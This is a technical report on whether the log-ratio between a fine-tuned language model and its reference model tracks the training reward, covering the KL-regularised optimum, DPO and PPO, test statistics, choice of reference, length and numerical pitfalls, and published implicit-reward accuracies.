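# Testing whether the log-probability ratio between a fine-tuned language model and its base model tracks reward

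## What the prediction says and where it comes from

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Most current models work one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A neural network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine picks the next one. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further with a narrower aim, such as giving helpful answers. A common way to fine-tune a model is to score its responses with a number, called the reward, and train it to increase the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this training.

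An exact formula describes the best result that procedure can attain. At this optimum, the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before equals the response's reward divided by the strength of the penalty, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the same prompt. If real models fit the formula, anyone who knows the penalty strength and can compute a model's probabilities before and after fine-tuning can recover the differences in the reward used in training between responses to the same prompt, without access to the reward itself.

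### Log-ratios and KL divergence

The formula concerns whole responses, while the network outputs probabilities for single tokens. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the response is a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats the language model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the policy π is the fine-tuned model and the action is a response. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model that fine-tuning started from.

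The log-ratio of a response is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), where log is the natural logarithm. A value of 0 means that fine-tuning left the response's probability unchanged, 1 means that fine-tuning made the response about 2.72 times as likely, and −1 means that it made the response less likely by the same factor.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses:

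KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], summed over all y

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is an average over text the policy generates, so it becomes large when the policy often produces text that is very improbable under the reference.

### Rewards from pairwise preferences

A reward r(x, y) can come from a program that checks an answer, or from a classifier that rates the tone of a text. Often it comes from people, who find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to a hidden score:

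P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Developers can fit an explicit reward model to a set of labelled pairs by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs one number. The chance of a response being preferred depends only on the difference in reward, so the absolute level can't be inferred from the choices.

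### The objective and its optimum

The training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The average is over responses y that the policy generates. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took this objective from KL control, a branch of control theory, and introduced it to the fine-tuning of neural sequence models. They applied it to networks that generated melodies, with a reward based on rules of music theory, and to networks that generated molecules. Ziegler and colleagues then used it to fine-tune the language model GPT-2 with a reward learned from human choices.

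The penalty is needed partly because a learned reward is reliable only on text similar to the text it was trained on. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a second reason, which would apply even to a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response and is no longer a useful distribution over text.

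The optimum takes three steps to find. Fix one prompt, and leave x out of the notation. First write the objective as a single sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Next define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms of this definition gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Finally, put that expression for r(y) into the sum. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

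J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence in the second term is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and the objective for any other policy is lower by exactly β KL(π‖π*), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also gives. The argument assumes that Z is finite and that the policy can be any distribution over responses.

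This report calls π* the tilted distribution.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert calls this distribution a "reward-tilted reference". *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the form to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975. The β in that paper is the inverse of the β used here. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior.

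Rearranged, the definition of π* is the prediction under test:

log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

For one prompt, a plot of log-ratio against reward should be a straight line with slope 1/β and an intercept that depends on log Z(x), the log-partition constant.

### Why only differences within a prompt count

The constant is a nuisance in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. It drops out when two responses to the same prompt are compared:

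log-ratio of y₁ − log-ratio of y₂ = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β

Log-ratios cannot be used to compare rewards across prompts. Suppose someone adds 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt. Z for that prompt grows by a factor of exp(10/β), which cancels in the definition of π*, so the optimal policy does not change. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, state that the policy identifies reward differences within a prompt, but identifies the absolute reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt. A log-ratio of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response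 had the higher reward.

### An example with three responses

Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Tilted probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
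| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, whose logarithm is 1.027. Each log-ratio is the reward minus 1.027, so the log-ratios are exactly 1 apart, like the rewards.

The tilted distribution has an average reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323, so its objective is 1.027, which again equals log Z. The unchanged reference has an objective of 0.7. Always answering C earns the full reward of 2, but its divergence of 1.609 reduces the objective to 0.391, which is worse than no fine-tuning.

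Response B has a positive reward, but its probability falls slightly. A response's probability rises only if its reward exceeds β log Z, so we can't infer the sign of the reward from the sign of the log-ratio.

Raising β to 2 halves the spacing of the log-ratios to 0.5 and gives tilted probabilities of 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353. Response A is now more probable than B, although B has the higher reward, because the reference model gave A a much higher probability than B. The log-ratios still rank the three responses by reward, so a test of the prediction has to use the ratio rather than the policy's probabilities alone.

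### How DPO uses the identity

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula into a training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and the identity expresses that difference through log-ratios, with log Z gone. Write y_w for the preferred response in a pair and y_l for the rejected one. Substituting the log-ratios for the rewards gives the DPO loss for that pair:

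−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Training lowers the average of this loss over a fixed set of labelled pairs. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The method uses no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training.

The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of this form. Rewards of this form can therefore represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows.

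A test of the prediction needs a reward that is defined independently of the log-ratio, such as human choices, an explicit reward model or a known scoring rule. Every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, however it was trained and however bad its responses are, so comparing its log-ratios with that reward compares a number with itself.

### How PPO pursues the same optimum

The older route is reinforcement learning, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, first tried on simulated robots and Atari games. In the version for language models, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and each response receives the penalised reward

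R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The objective J is the average of R over the policy's responses. The reward usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). At each point in a response, a learned value function estimates the total reward minus penalty still to come. PPO makes a token more likely if the outcome is better than the estimate and less likely if it is worse.

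PPO makes several passes over each batch before it samples again, and a clipping rule limits how far those passes move the policy. With the typical setting of 0.2, the objective stops improving once a token's probability ratio rises above 1.2 if the outcome favours the token, or falls below 0.8 if it doesn't. This ratio differs from the one in the prediction because its denominator is the policy that generated the current batch, which changes every round, rather than the frozen reference.

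PPO never computes Z or π*. It moves towards the optimum by sampling, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) classes it as an approximate optimiser of the objective.

### An identity at the optimum only

The derivation describes the best policy but doesn't show that training finds it. Ziegler and colleagues tested this early on with a 124-million-parameter model and a known reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. They estimated the optimum by generating many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β), then compared its average reward with PPO's at equal divergence. After 2 million training continuations, PPO was still well short of the optimum, but further training closed most of the gap. At large divergences, they could not generate enough samples to estimate the optimum.

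Rafailov and colleagues later compared methods on film reviews in 22 training runs. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. An exact optimum for the true reward has the highest possible average reward at its divergence, so the PPO runs trained on that reward did not reach an exact optimum.

When β is small, averages of this kind can also be nearly optimal even though the policy's log-ratios are far from the predicted ones. The shortfall in the objective is β KL(π‖π*), so with β = 0.1, a policy that misses the best value by 0.5 has a KL divergence of 5 from the tilted distribution π*.

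The training algorithm can also cause a mismatch. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, and finds that the usual way of estimating its KL penalty gives a biased gradient. Training with this estimate therefore does not quite optimize the objective in the derivation.

The prediction can also fail because of limits in the model. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the closed form assumes a policy that can represent any distribution, while a real network has a limited number of parameters. In their smallest example, one parameter controls the probabilities of three responses and can raise the first only by lowering the second. The second has the highest reward, but most of the comparisons are between the first and the third. DPO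 then favours the first, and the average reward drops below that of the reference, even with unlimited and error-free preference data. The example does not show how closely real next-token models can represent the tilted distribution.

The prediction also requires a KL penalty towards a fixed reference. Lambert reports that many recent recipes have no such penalty, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. When β is zero, r/β is undefined, so a log-ratio that doesn't track reward in such a model is not evidence against the theory.

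## Setting up the test: models, responses and statistics

Every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, as the previous section noted, so any two language models fit the prediction for some reward. With r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the normalising sum becomes

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) × π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) = 1

so log Z is 0 and every log-ratio equals r/β exactly. The only condition is that both models give nonzero probability to the same responses, which is easy to meet. *RFG* (2025), which applies the formula to models that write by gradually filling in masked tokens, notes that the ratio is always finite because token probabilities come from a softmax, a function whose outputs are never exactly zero.

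Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, state the result for any pair of models and apply it to two that were developed separately, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a weighted version of that reward is highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". The formula applies even though nobody trained Llama from Gemma on this reward.

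A valid test uses a reward chosen before any log-ratios are computed. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the right reward is the score used in training. DPO is harder to test because its training data record which response was preferred but don't include scores. If a program or a reward model chose the preferred responses, its scores can serve as the reward. If people chose them, a tester can use preferences held out from training, or fit an explicit reward model to the same data and accept that its errors will affect the test.

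### Four claims and their statistics

The prediction contains four claims, in rising order of strength. Write ℓ for the log-ratio of a response.

1. Of two responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher reward has the higher log-ratio. The statistic is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which this holds. Guessing gives 50%.
2. Within a prompt, the log-ratio rises in a straight line with the reward. The statistic is the within-prompt correlation: subtract each prompt's mean from its rewards and its log-ratios, then correlate what remains.
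3. The line has slope 1/β. The statistic is the slope from a regression with a separate constant for each prompt, Σ(r − r̄)(ℓ − ℓ̄) / Σ(r − r̄)², where r̄ and ℓ̄ are the means for the prompt and the sums run over all responses to all prompts.
4. One constant per prompt accounts for everything else, so ℓ − r/β is the same number for every response to a prompt. The statistic is the residual variance: square the distances from the fitted lines, add them up, and divide by the number of responses minus the number of prompts minus one. It should be zero apart from numerical error.

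A good result on one claim is weak evidence for the next. For example, doubling every log-ratio leaves pair accuracy and correlation unchanged but doubles the slope. The kind of reward also limits what a test can detect. Many reinforcement learning runs give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two reward levels always lie on a straight line, so these runs can't test the second claim for curvature.

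The three-response example from the previous section shows how the statistics can give conflicting results. The reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and β was 1. Suppose training stops at a policy with probabilities 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45 instead of the optimal 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

| Response | Reward | Policy | Log-ratio | Predicted log-ratio | Fitted line | Residual |
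|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | −0.916 | −1.027 | −0.847 | −0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.35 | 0.154 | −0.027 | 0.016 | 0.14 |
| C | 2 | 0.45 | 0.811 | 0.973 | 0.880 | −0.07 |

All three pairs are in the right order, so pair accuracy is 100%, and the correlation is 0.99. The slope is 0.86 instead of 1, and the residual variance is 0.029 instead of 0. The misfit is clearer in the gaps between neighbouring responses. The log-ratio rises by 1.07 from A to B but by only 0.66 from B to C, and both figures should be 1. A test that used only pair accuracy or correlation would show a near-perfect match. The policy is also almost optimal on the training objective, with a value of 1.014 against a maximum of 1.027.

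If the measured reward is a noisy estimate of the true reward, the fitted slope is too low even when the fine-tuned model is an exact optimum. For example, random error with half the within-prompt variance of the true reward lowers the slope by a third. A slope below 1/β is therefore ambiguous unless the tester has the reward used in training.

### Keeping prompts separate

Because log Z differs between prompts, a single line fitted to the responses to many prompts can fit poorly even when the fit within each prompt is perfect. Suppose the exact-optimum example had a second prompt with the same probabilities but rewards of 10, 11 and 12. Its log-ratios would match the first prompt's, since adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy. The correlation and slope would both be 1 within each prompt, but pooling the six responses would give a correlation of 0.16 and a slope of 0.03.

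Pooling can also make a weak relation look strong when some prompts score higher than others on both measures. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compares two log-probabilities that one model assigns to the same responses. The first is a reward for being indistinguishable, and the second is the model's judgment that the response is correct. Over all responses, the second score explained 31%, 41%, 63% and 77% of the variance of the first in four domains. Within prompts it explained only 5%, 29%, 34% and 53%. Neither score is a log-ratio between a policy and its reference, but pooling can inflate the relation in a scatter plot of log-ratio against reward in the same way.

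### Choosing the reference

Fine-tuning usually has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the original base model to imitate example responses, and preference or reward training follows. The log-ratio of the finished model to the base model is a sum over the two stages:

log(π_final/π_base) = log(π_final/π_SFT) + log(π_SFT/π_base)

Only the first term on the right is predicted to track the reward. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) specifies that the reference in the objective for that last stage is the model immediately after SFT. The second term reflects the imitated examples. It adds to the residual variance if it is unrelated to the reward, and also changes the slope if it rises or falls with the reward.

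Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, measured the training stages separately for a released family of 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. They scored the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,850 prompts that each have one preferred and one rejected response. The ratio of the DPO model to its SFT model reached an average accuracy of 77.2%. Replacing the SFT model with the base model in the denominator lowered the average to 71.9%, and lowered accuracy on the safety questions from 82.4% to 62.8%. The ratio of the SFT model to the base model reached 67.0%, although neither model had preference training. A log-ratio can therefore score well above the 50% expected from guessing without the training that the theory describes, so 50% is too low a bar for the first claim.

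Xu and colleagues also examined models trained with several rounds of DPO, in which each round takes the previous round's model as its reference. Dividing by the base model's probabilities gave higher accuracy than dividing by those of the matching reference. This seems to contradict the theory, but the theory's prediction concerns only the last round's reward, which a benchmark's preferred answers need not follow. The ratio to the base model may also contain more signal because it spans all the rounds. If two rounds reach their optima for the same reward and the same β, the log-ratio across both is 2r/β plus a constant.

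In a further test of 221 pairings of released models, accuracy rose with the gap in chat quality between the two models and was about 50% where there was almost no gap. This finding helps people who want cheap preference labels, but most of these pairings are not a policy and its reference, so the theory does not apply to them.

Recent work on released models meets the practical problem that the right reference is often missing. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, scores responses by the summed log-ratio of a released DPO model, which works only because the matching SFT model is also public. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, wanted the log-ratio of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 to its version before reinforcement learning, but could not obtain that version. Their default substitute was the base version of the small model that they were training to imitate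 the large one. This makes the ratio noisier, they argue, because it then includes the differences between the two base models. Adding the log-ratio of the small base model to the large one removes those differences:

log(π_final/π_small base) + log(π_small base/π_large base) = log(π_final/π_large base)

To test the correction, Yang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model themselves, so they had the model from before and after training. They then used the ratio as a reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The corrected ratio consistently gave better results in mathematics and programming. This is indirect evidence that the matched reference gives a cleaner reward, because they measured the small model's accuracy and not how closely the log-ratio fit the reward.

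Some evaluations leave out the reference model. When the reference is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1, so the score depends only on the policy's probability. This measures ranking accuracy, which the prediction does not cover, as the three-response example showed at a β of 2. *RewardBench* (2024) and *RM-Bench* (2024) both report that DPO models pick the preferred response less often when scored without their references.

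### How the reference and β affect DPO in practice

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied both β and the reference model. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, Tulu 2 and one from the Mistral family, on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Other language models wrote the responses in this dataset, and GPT-4 gave each one an explicit score.

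They tried five values of β. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.005, ranking accuracy on validation pairs rose from 0.495 to 0.704 for the Mistral model and from 0.462 to 0.680 for Tulu 2, while reward accuracy stayed between 0.72 and 0.78. At the optimum, a 20-fold drop in β would make the slope of the log-probability ratio against reward 20 times as steep. Such a change barely affects pair accuracy, so pair accuracy can't show whether a model responded to β as the theory requires.

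The Mistral model gave its best answers at a β of 0.01 and Tulu 2 at 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for both. At 0.005, the Mistral model's answers got worse and Tulu 2 produced degenerate text. A test at very small β may therefore use a model that no longer works properly.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same models against references other than the starting model. The Mistral model did best with a stronger Mistral model as its reference, at a β of 1. In such a run, the prediction concerns the reference model in the loss, so a tester who uses the starting checkpoint instead will compute the wrong ratio.

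Tulu 2 did best with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as its reference, although the two models split text into different tokens. Each model can still score a full response in its own tokens, so a log-ratio for the whole response makes sense for such a pair, but a token-by-token ratio does not.

A test should also reproduce the system message and chat formatting of the training run, since x in the formula is everything that comes before the response. When Xu and colleagues added one sentence, "You are a helpful AI assistant.", to the prompts for both models in their ratio, overall accuracy rose from 77.2% to 80.1%, and accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 73.8% to 87.8%.

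### Choosing the responses

The choice of responses affects every statistic for a real policy, though it would make no difference at an exact optimum, where the prediction holds for every possible response.

Samples from the reference model are the simplest option. They cover the text the reference model is likely to produce, and they aren't selected for a high log-ratio. But very good responses may be rare among them, even if the policy now produces such responses most of the time.

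Samples from the policy reflect the text that users would see, but their rewards usually vary less than those of samples from the reference, which lowers the correlation even when the log-ratios are equally accurate. Suppose that β is 0.25 in the three-response example and that each log-ratio equals its predicted value plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. Among samples from the reference, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.78 and the correlation is 0.95. The tilted distribution gives response C a probability of 97%, so the standard deviation of the reward among its samples is only 0.17 and the correlation is 0.56. The slope is 4 in both cases. Published correlations are therefore hard to compare without the spread of rewards within prompts.

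The policy also produces responses more often when their log-ratio is too high for their reward, so its samples over-represent them. This shifts the fitted constant, and also changes the slope if these errors are larger at some reward levels than at others.

Responses from a third model can vary widely in quality, and their selection doesn't depend on the policy or the reference. DPO often trains on such text, as in UltraFeedback. PPO updates the policy only on its own responses, so for a PPO model, responses from elsewhere test how far the relation generalises beyond training. The policy and the reference may also both assign such text very low probability, which makes the log-ratio a small difference between two large negative numbers. Christian and colleagues had this problem with single tokens, where the raw log-ratio was extreme for junk tokens that neither model would ever output. They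 multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Of their measures, this weighted score was the best at recovering ten words whose probability they had deliberately raised. It is useful for finding what changed, but it no longer equals r/β plus a constant.

The source of the responses can change a study's conclusion. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Park and colleagues that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on pairs like those in the training data, but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy.

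Selecting responses by their log-ratio is even riskier, because a linear trend in ordinary samples may not hold where the log-ratio is highest. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports a strong linear correlation between implicit and explicit reward for models trained with DPO. It also generates text with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens whose probability rose most from the reference to the policy. As the decoding relied more heavily on that ratio, the implicit reward kept rising, but the explicit reward rose sharply and then levelled off.

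### Length and the end-of-sequence token

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so small changes add up in long responses. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) writes the DPO comparison as the difference between two such sums and argues that it overstates or understates the difference in quality when the responses differ in length. If fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of an average token by 0.02, a 100-token response has a log-ratio of −2 and a 500-token response has −10, regardless of their content. At a β of 0.1, this gap of 8 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.8.

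The drift can also favour long responses. When *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used the implicit reward to choose between a model's own responses, the responses it chose were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected. After subtracting a penalty for length, they were on average 21 characters shorter.

The training reward may favour long answers, so a correlation between log-ratio and length can be consistent with the prediction. To check whether length still matters once the reward is known, a tester can add length to the regression as a second predictor. Its coefficient should be zero if the prediction holds.

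Dividing the log-ratio by length is not a remedy unless the training loss did the same, because the derivation concerns the probability of the whole response. For standard DPO, the right quantity is therefore the sum over tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes an exception, a model trained with a version of DPO that uses the mean log-ratio per token and a β of 5. This is equivalent to weighting the sum by 0.05 for a 100-token response and by 0.01 for a 500-token one. No single β applied to the sum describes this model, so the mean is the right quantity for testing it.

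Each sum should include the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the response. Without it, the product of token probabilities is the chance that a response begins with this text, not that this text is the whole response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) explains that the training loss of an explicit reward model applies only at this token, while DPO's applies to every token. A response that hits a length limit has no end-of-sequence token, so its log-ratio and its reward may both be wrong. The safest course is to drop these responses and report how many there were.

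Leaving out the end-of-sequence token can have a large effect. Liu and colleagues averaged the change in log-probability for each token in the vocabulary over their validation set. Most tokens became less likely, and a few changed enormously. They give the example of an average log-difference of −10, which means that a token became about 22,000 times less likely. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token fell the most. The fall was larger at smaller β, and the models' outputs became longer.

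The probability of the end-of-sequence token depends on the response, so the constant for each prompt does not absorb the token's contribution, as it would if the token added exactly −10 to every response. In the DPO models, the log-probability of this token differed more between preferred and rejected responses than in models trained without a reference, so the token carries part of the preference signal.

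### Sampling settings and numerical error

The settings used to generate a response are separate from the calculation that scores it. Generation software often divides the network's outputs by a temperature before the softmax, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens, for example through top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. These settings narrow the range of responses, much as sampling from a sharper policy does. Yang and colleagues sampled their evaluation responses with temperature and top-p both at 1.0, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

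The scores should normally come from the full distribution at temperature 1. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.988 and 0.012, and the log-probability of the second token falls from −2.30 to −4.41. Truncation distorts the scores more, because any response that contains a removed token has a probability of zero, so its log-ratio is minus infinity or undefined. The decoding rule in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, for example, removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

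Rounding is the last source of error. Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, and in the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Programs for fast generation and for training also compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, and Yang and colleagues had to correct for this mismatch during training. Over 2,000 tokens, independent random errors of 0.01 per token add up to only about 0.45 because they partly cancel, while a consistent error of 0.001 per token adds up to 2.

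Numerical differences between programs or batch sizes matter more when β is large, because the predicted gaps in log-ratio are smaller. If two rewards differ by 0.5, the predicted gap is 5 at a β of 0.1 but only 0.5 at a β of 1. A simple check is to score the reference model against itself, with one copy running in each program or at each batch size used in the study. Every log-ratio should be zero, so the spread of the measured values is the smallest residual the test can detect.

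## Testing the order: how often DPO's implicit reward picks the preferred response

DPO's training data usually lack scores, so most tests on DPO models use preference labels in place of rewards and check the weakest of the four claims. This claim is that the response with the higher reward has the higher log-ratio. The usual statistic is reward accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Published accuracies range from 2% to over 99%, and much of this variation comes from how much the test responses differ from those in training.

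### How to measure reward accuracy

The tester needs labelled pairs from outside the training data. A pair counts as correct if the preferred response has the higher log-ratio. The tester can ignore β and log Z because neither affects the order of two responses to the same prompt. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a correct answer, so a model that gives every response the same reward scores 50%.

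Small test sets give rough figures. With 200 pairs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

Even a model that exactly optimised the labellers' true reward would score below 100%, because labels are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a reward advantage of 0.5 wins 62% of comparisons, and one with an advantage of 2 wins 88%. If half the pairs have the smaller advantage and half the larger, the optimal model scores 75%. *RewardBench* puts the ceiling for some older sets of human labels at 60% to 70%, because annotators disagree. An accuracy of 65% could therefore be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how noisy the labels are.

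An explicit reward model trained on the same labels gives a baseline for the implicit reward's accuracy. In Razin and colleagues' design, both kinds of reward model start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward. The explicit model applies one linear layer to the hidden representation of the prompt and response, the list of numbers the network computes from the text. The implicit model uses β times the log-ratio. Noisy labels limit both models, so any gap in accuracy comes from expressing the reward as a log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues proved that implicit rewards can represent any Bradley–Terry preferences, so in principle there need be no gap.

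The two models may need different training settings. It is reasonable either to tune each separately and compare the best versions, or to use common settings and check that both models fit the training pairs equally well. Razin and colleagues did the second, and in their main experiments both kinds of model ordered more than 99.3% of training pairs correctly.

### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

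Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made an early systematic comparison and tuned the two kinds of model separately. They started from versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B already trained to follow instructions. They then trained each model on one of three preference datasets, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and people labelled the other two. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets, which included summaries and answers based on web searches. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

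| Model | Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
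| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of experiments, so neither had an advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most. For Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate on held-out HH-RLHF pairs but 2.0 points less accurate on the other datasets.

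Some individual test sets are exceptions. When Gemma-2B was trained on Arena, the implicit reward was about a point more accurate on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. When the same model was trained on HH-RLHF, it was 5 points less accurate on Nectar.

Datasets differ in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed each separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4 label the pairs. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests. The second result is relevant to testing the prediction on text from a third model.

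### Using the implicit reward to label new data

A less accurate reward can still be good enough for training. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO, in which the current model generates several responses to each new prompt, a reward picks the best and the worst, and the model trains on those pairs before the next round. They started with a Gemma-2B model already trained with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback and sampled eight responses per prompt. They measured performance with AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with GPT-4's and adjusts for length.

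The win rate against GPT-4 was 10.09% before the extra rounds. After two rounds, it was 13.86% with labels from the explicit reward and 11.13% with labels from the implicit reward, so the gain from the implicit reward was about a quarter as large. These results are for a single 2-billion-parameter model.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* reports much larger gains without any explicit reward. The method samples 16 responses per prompt, scores them by the implicit reward minus a length penalty, and mixes in pairs from the original preference data. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr-7B and from 18.20% to 27.55% for a Llama-3-8B model. Performance did not keep improving beyond three rounds.

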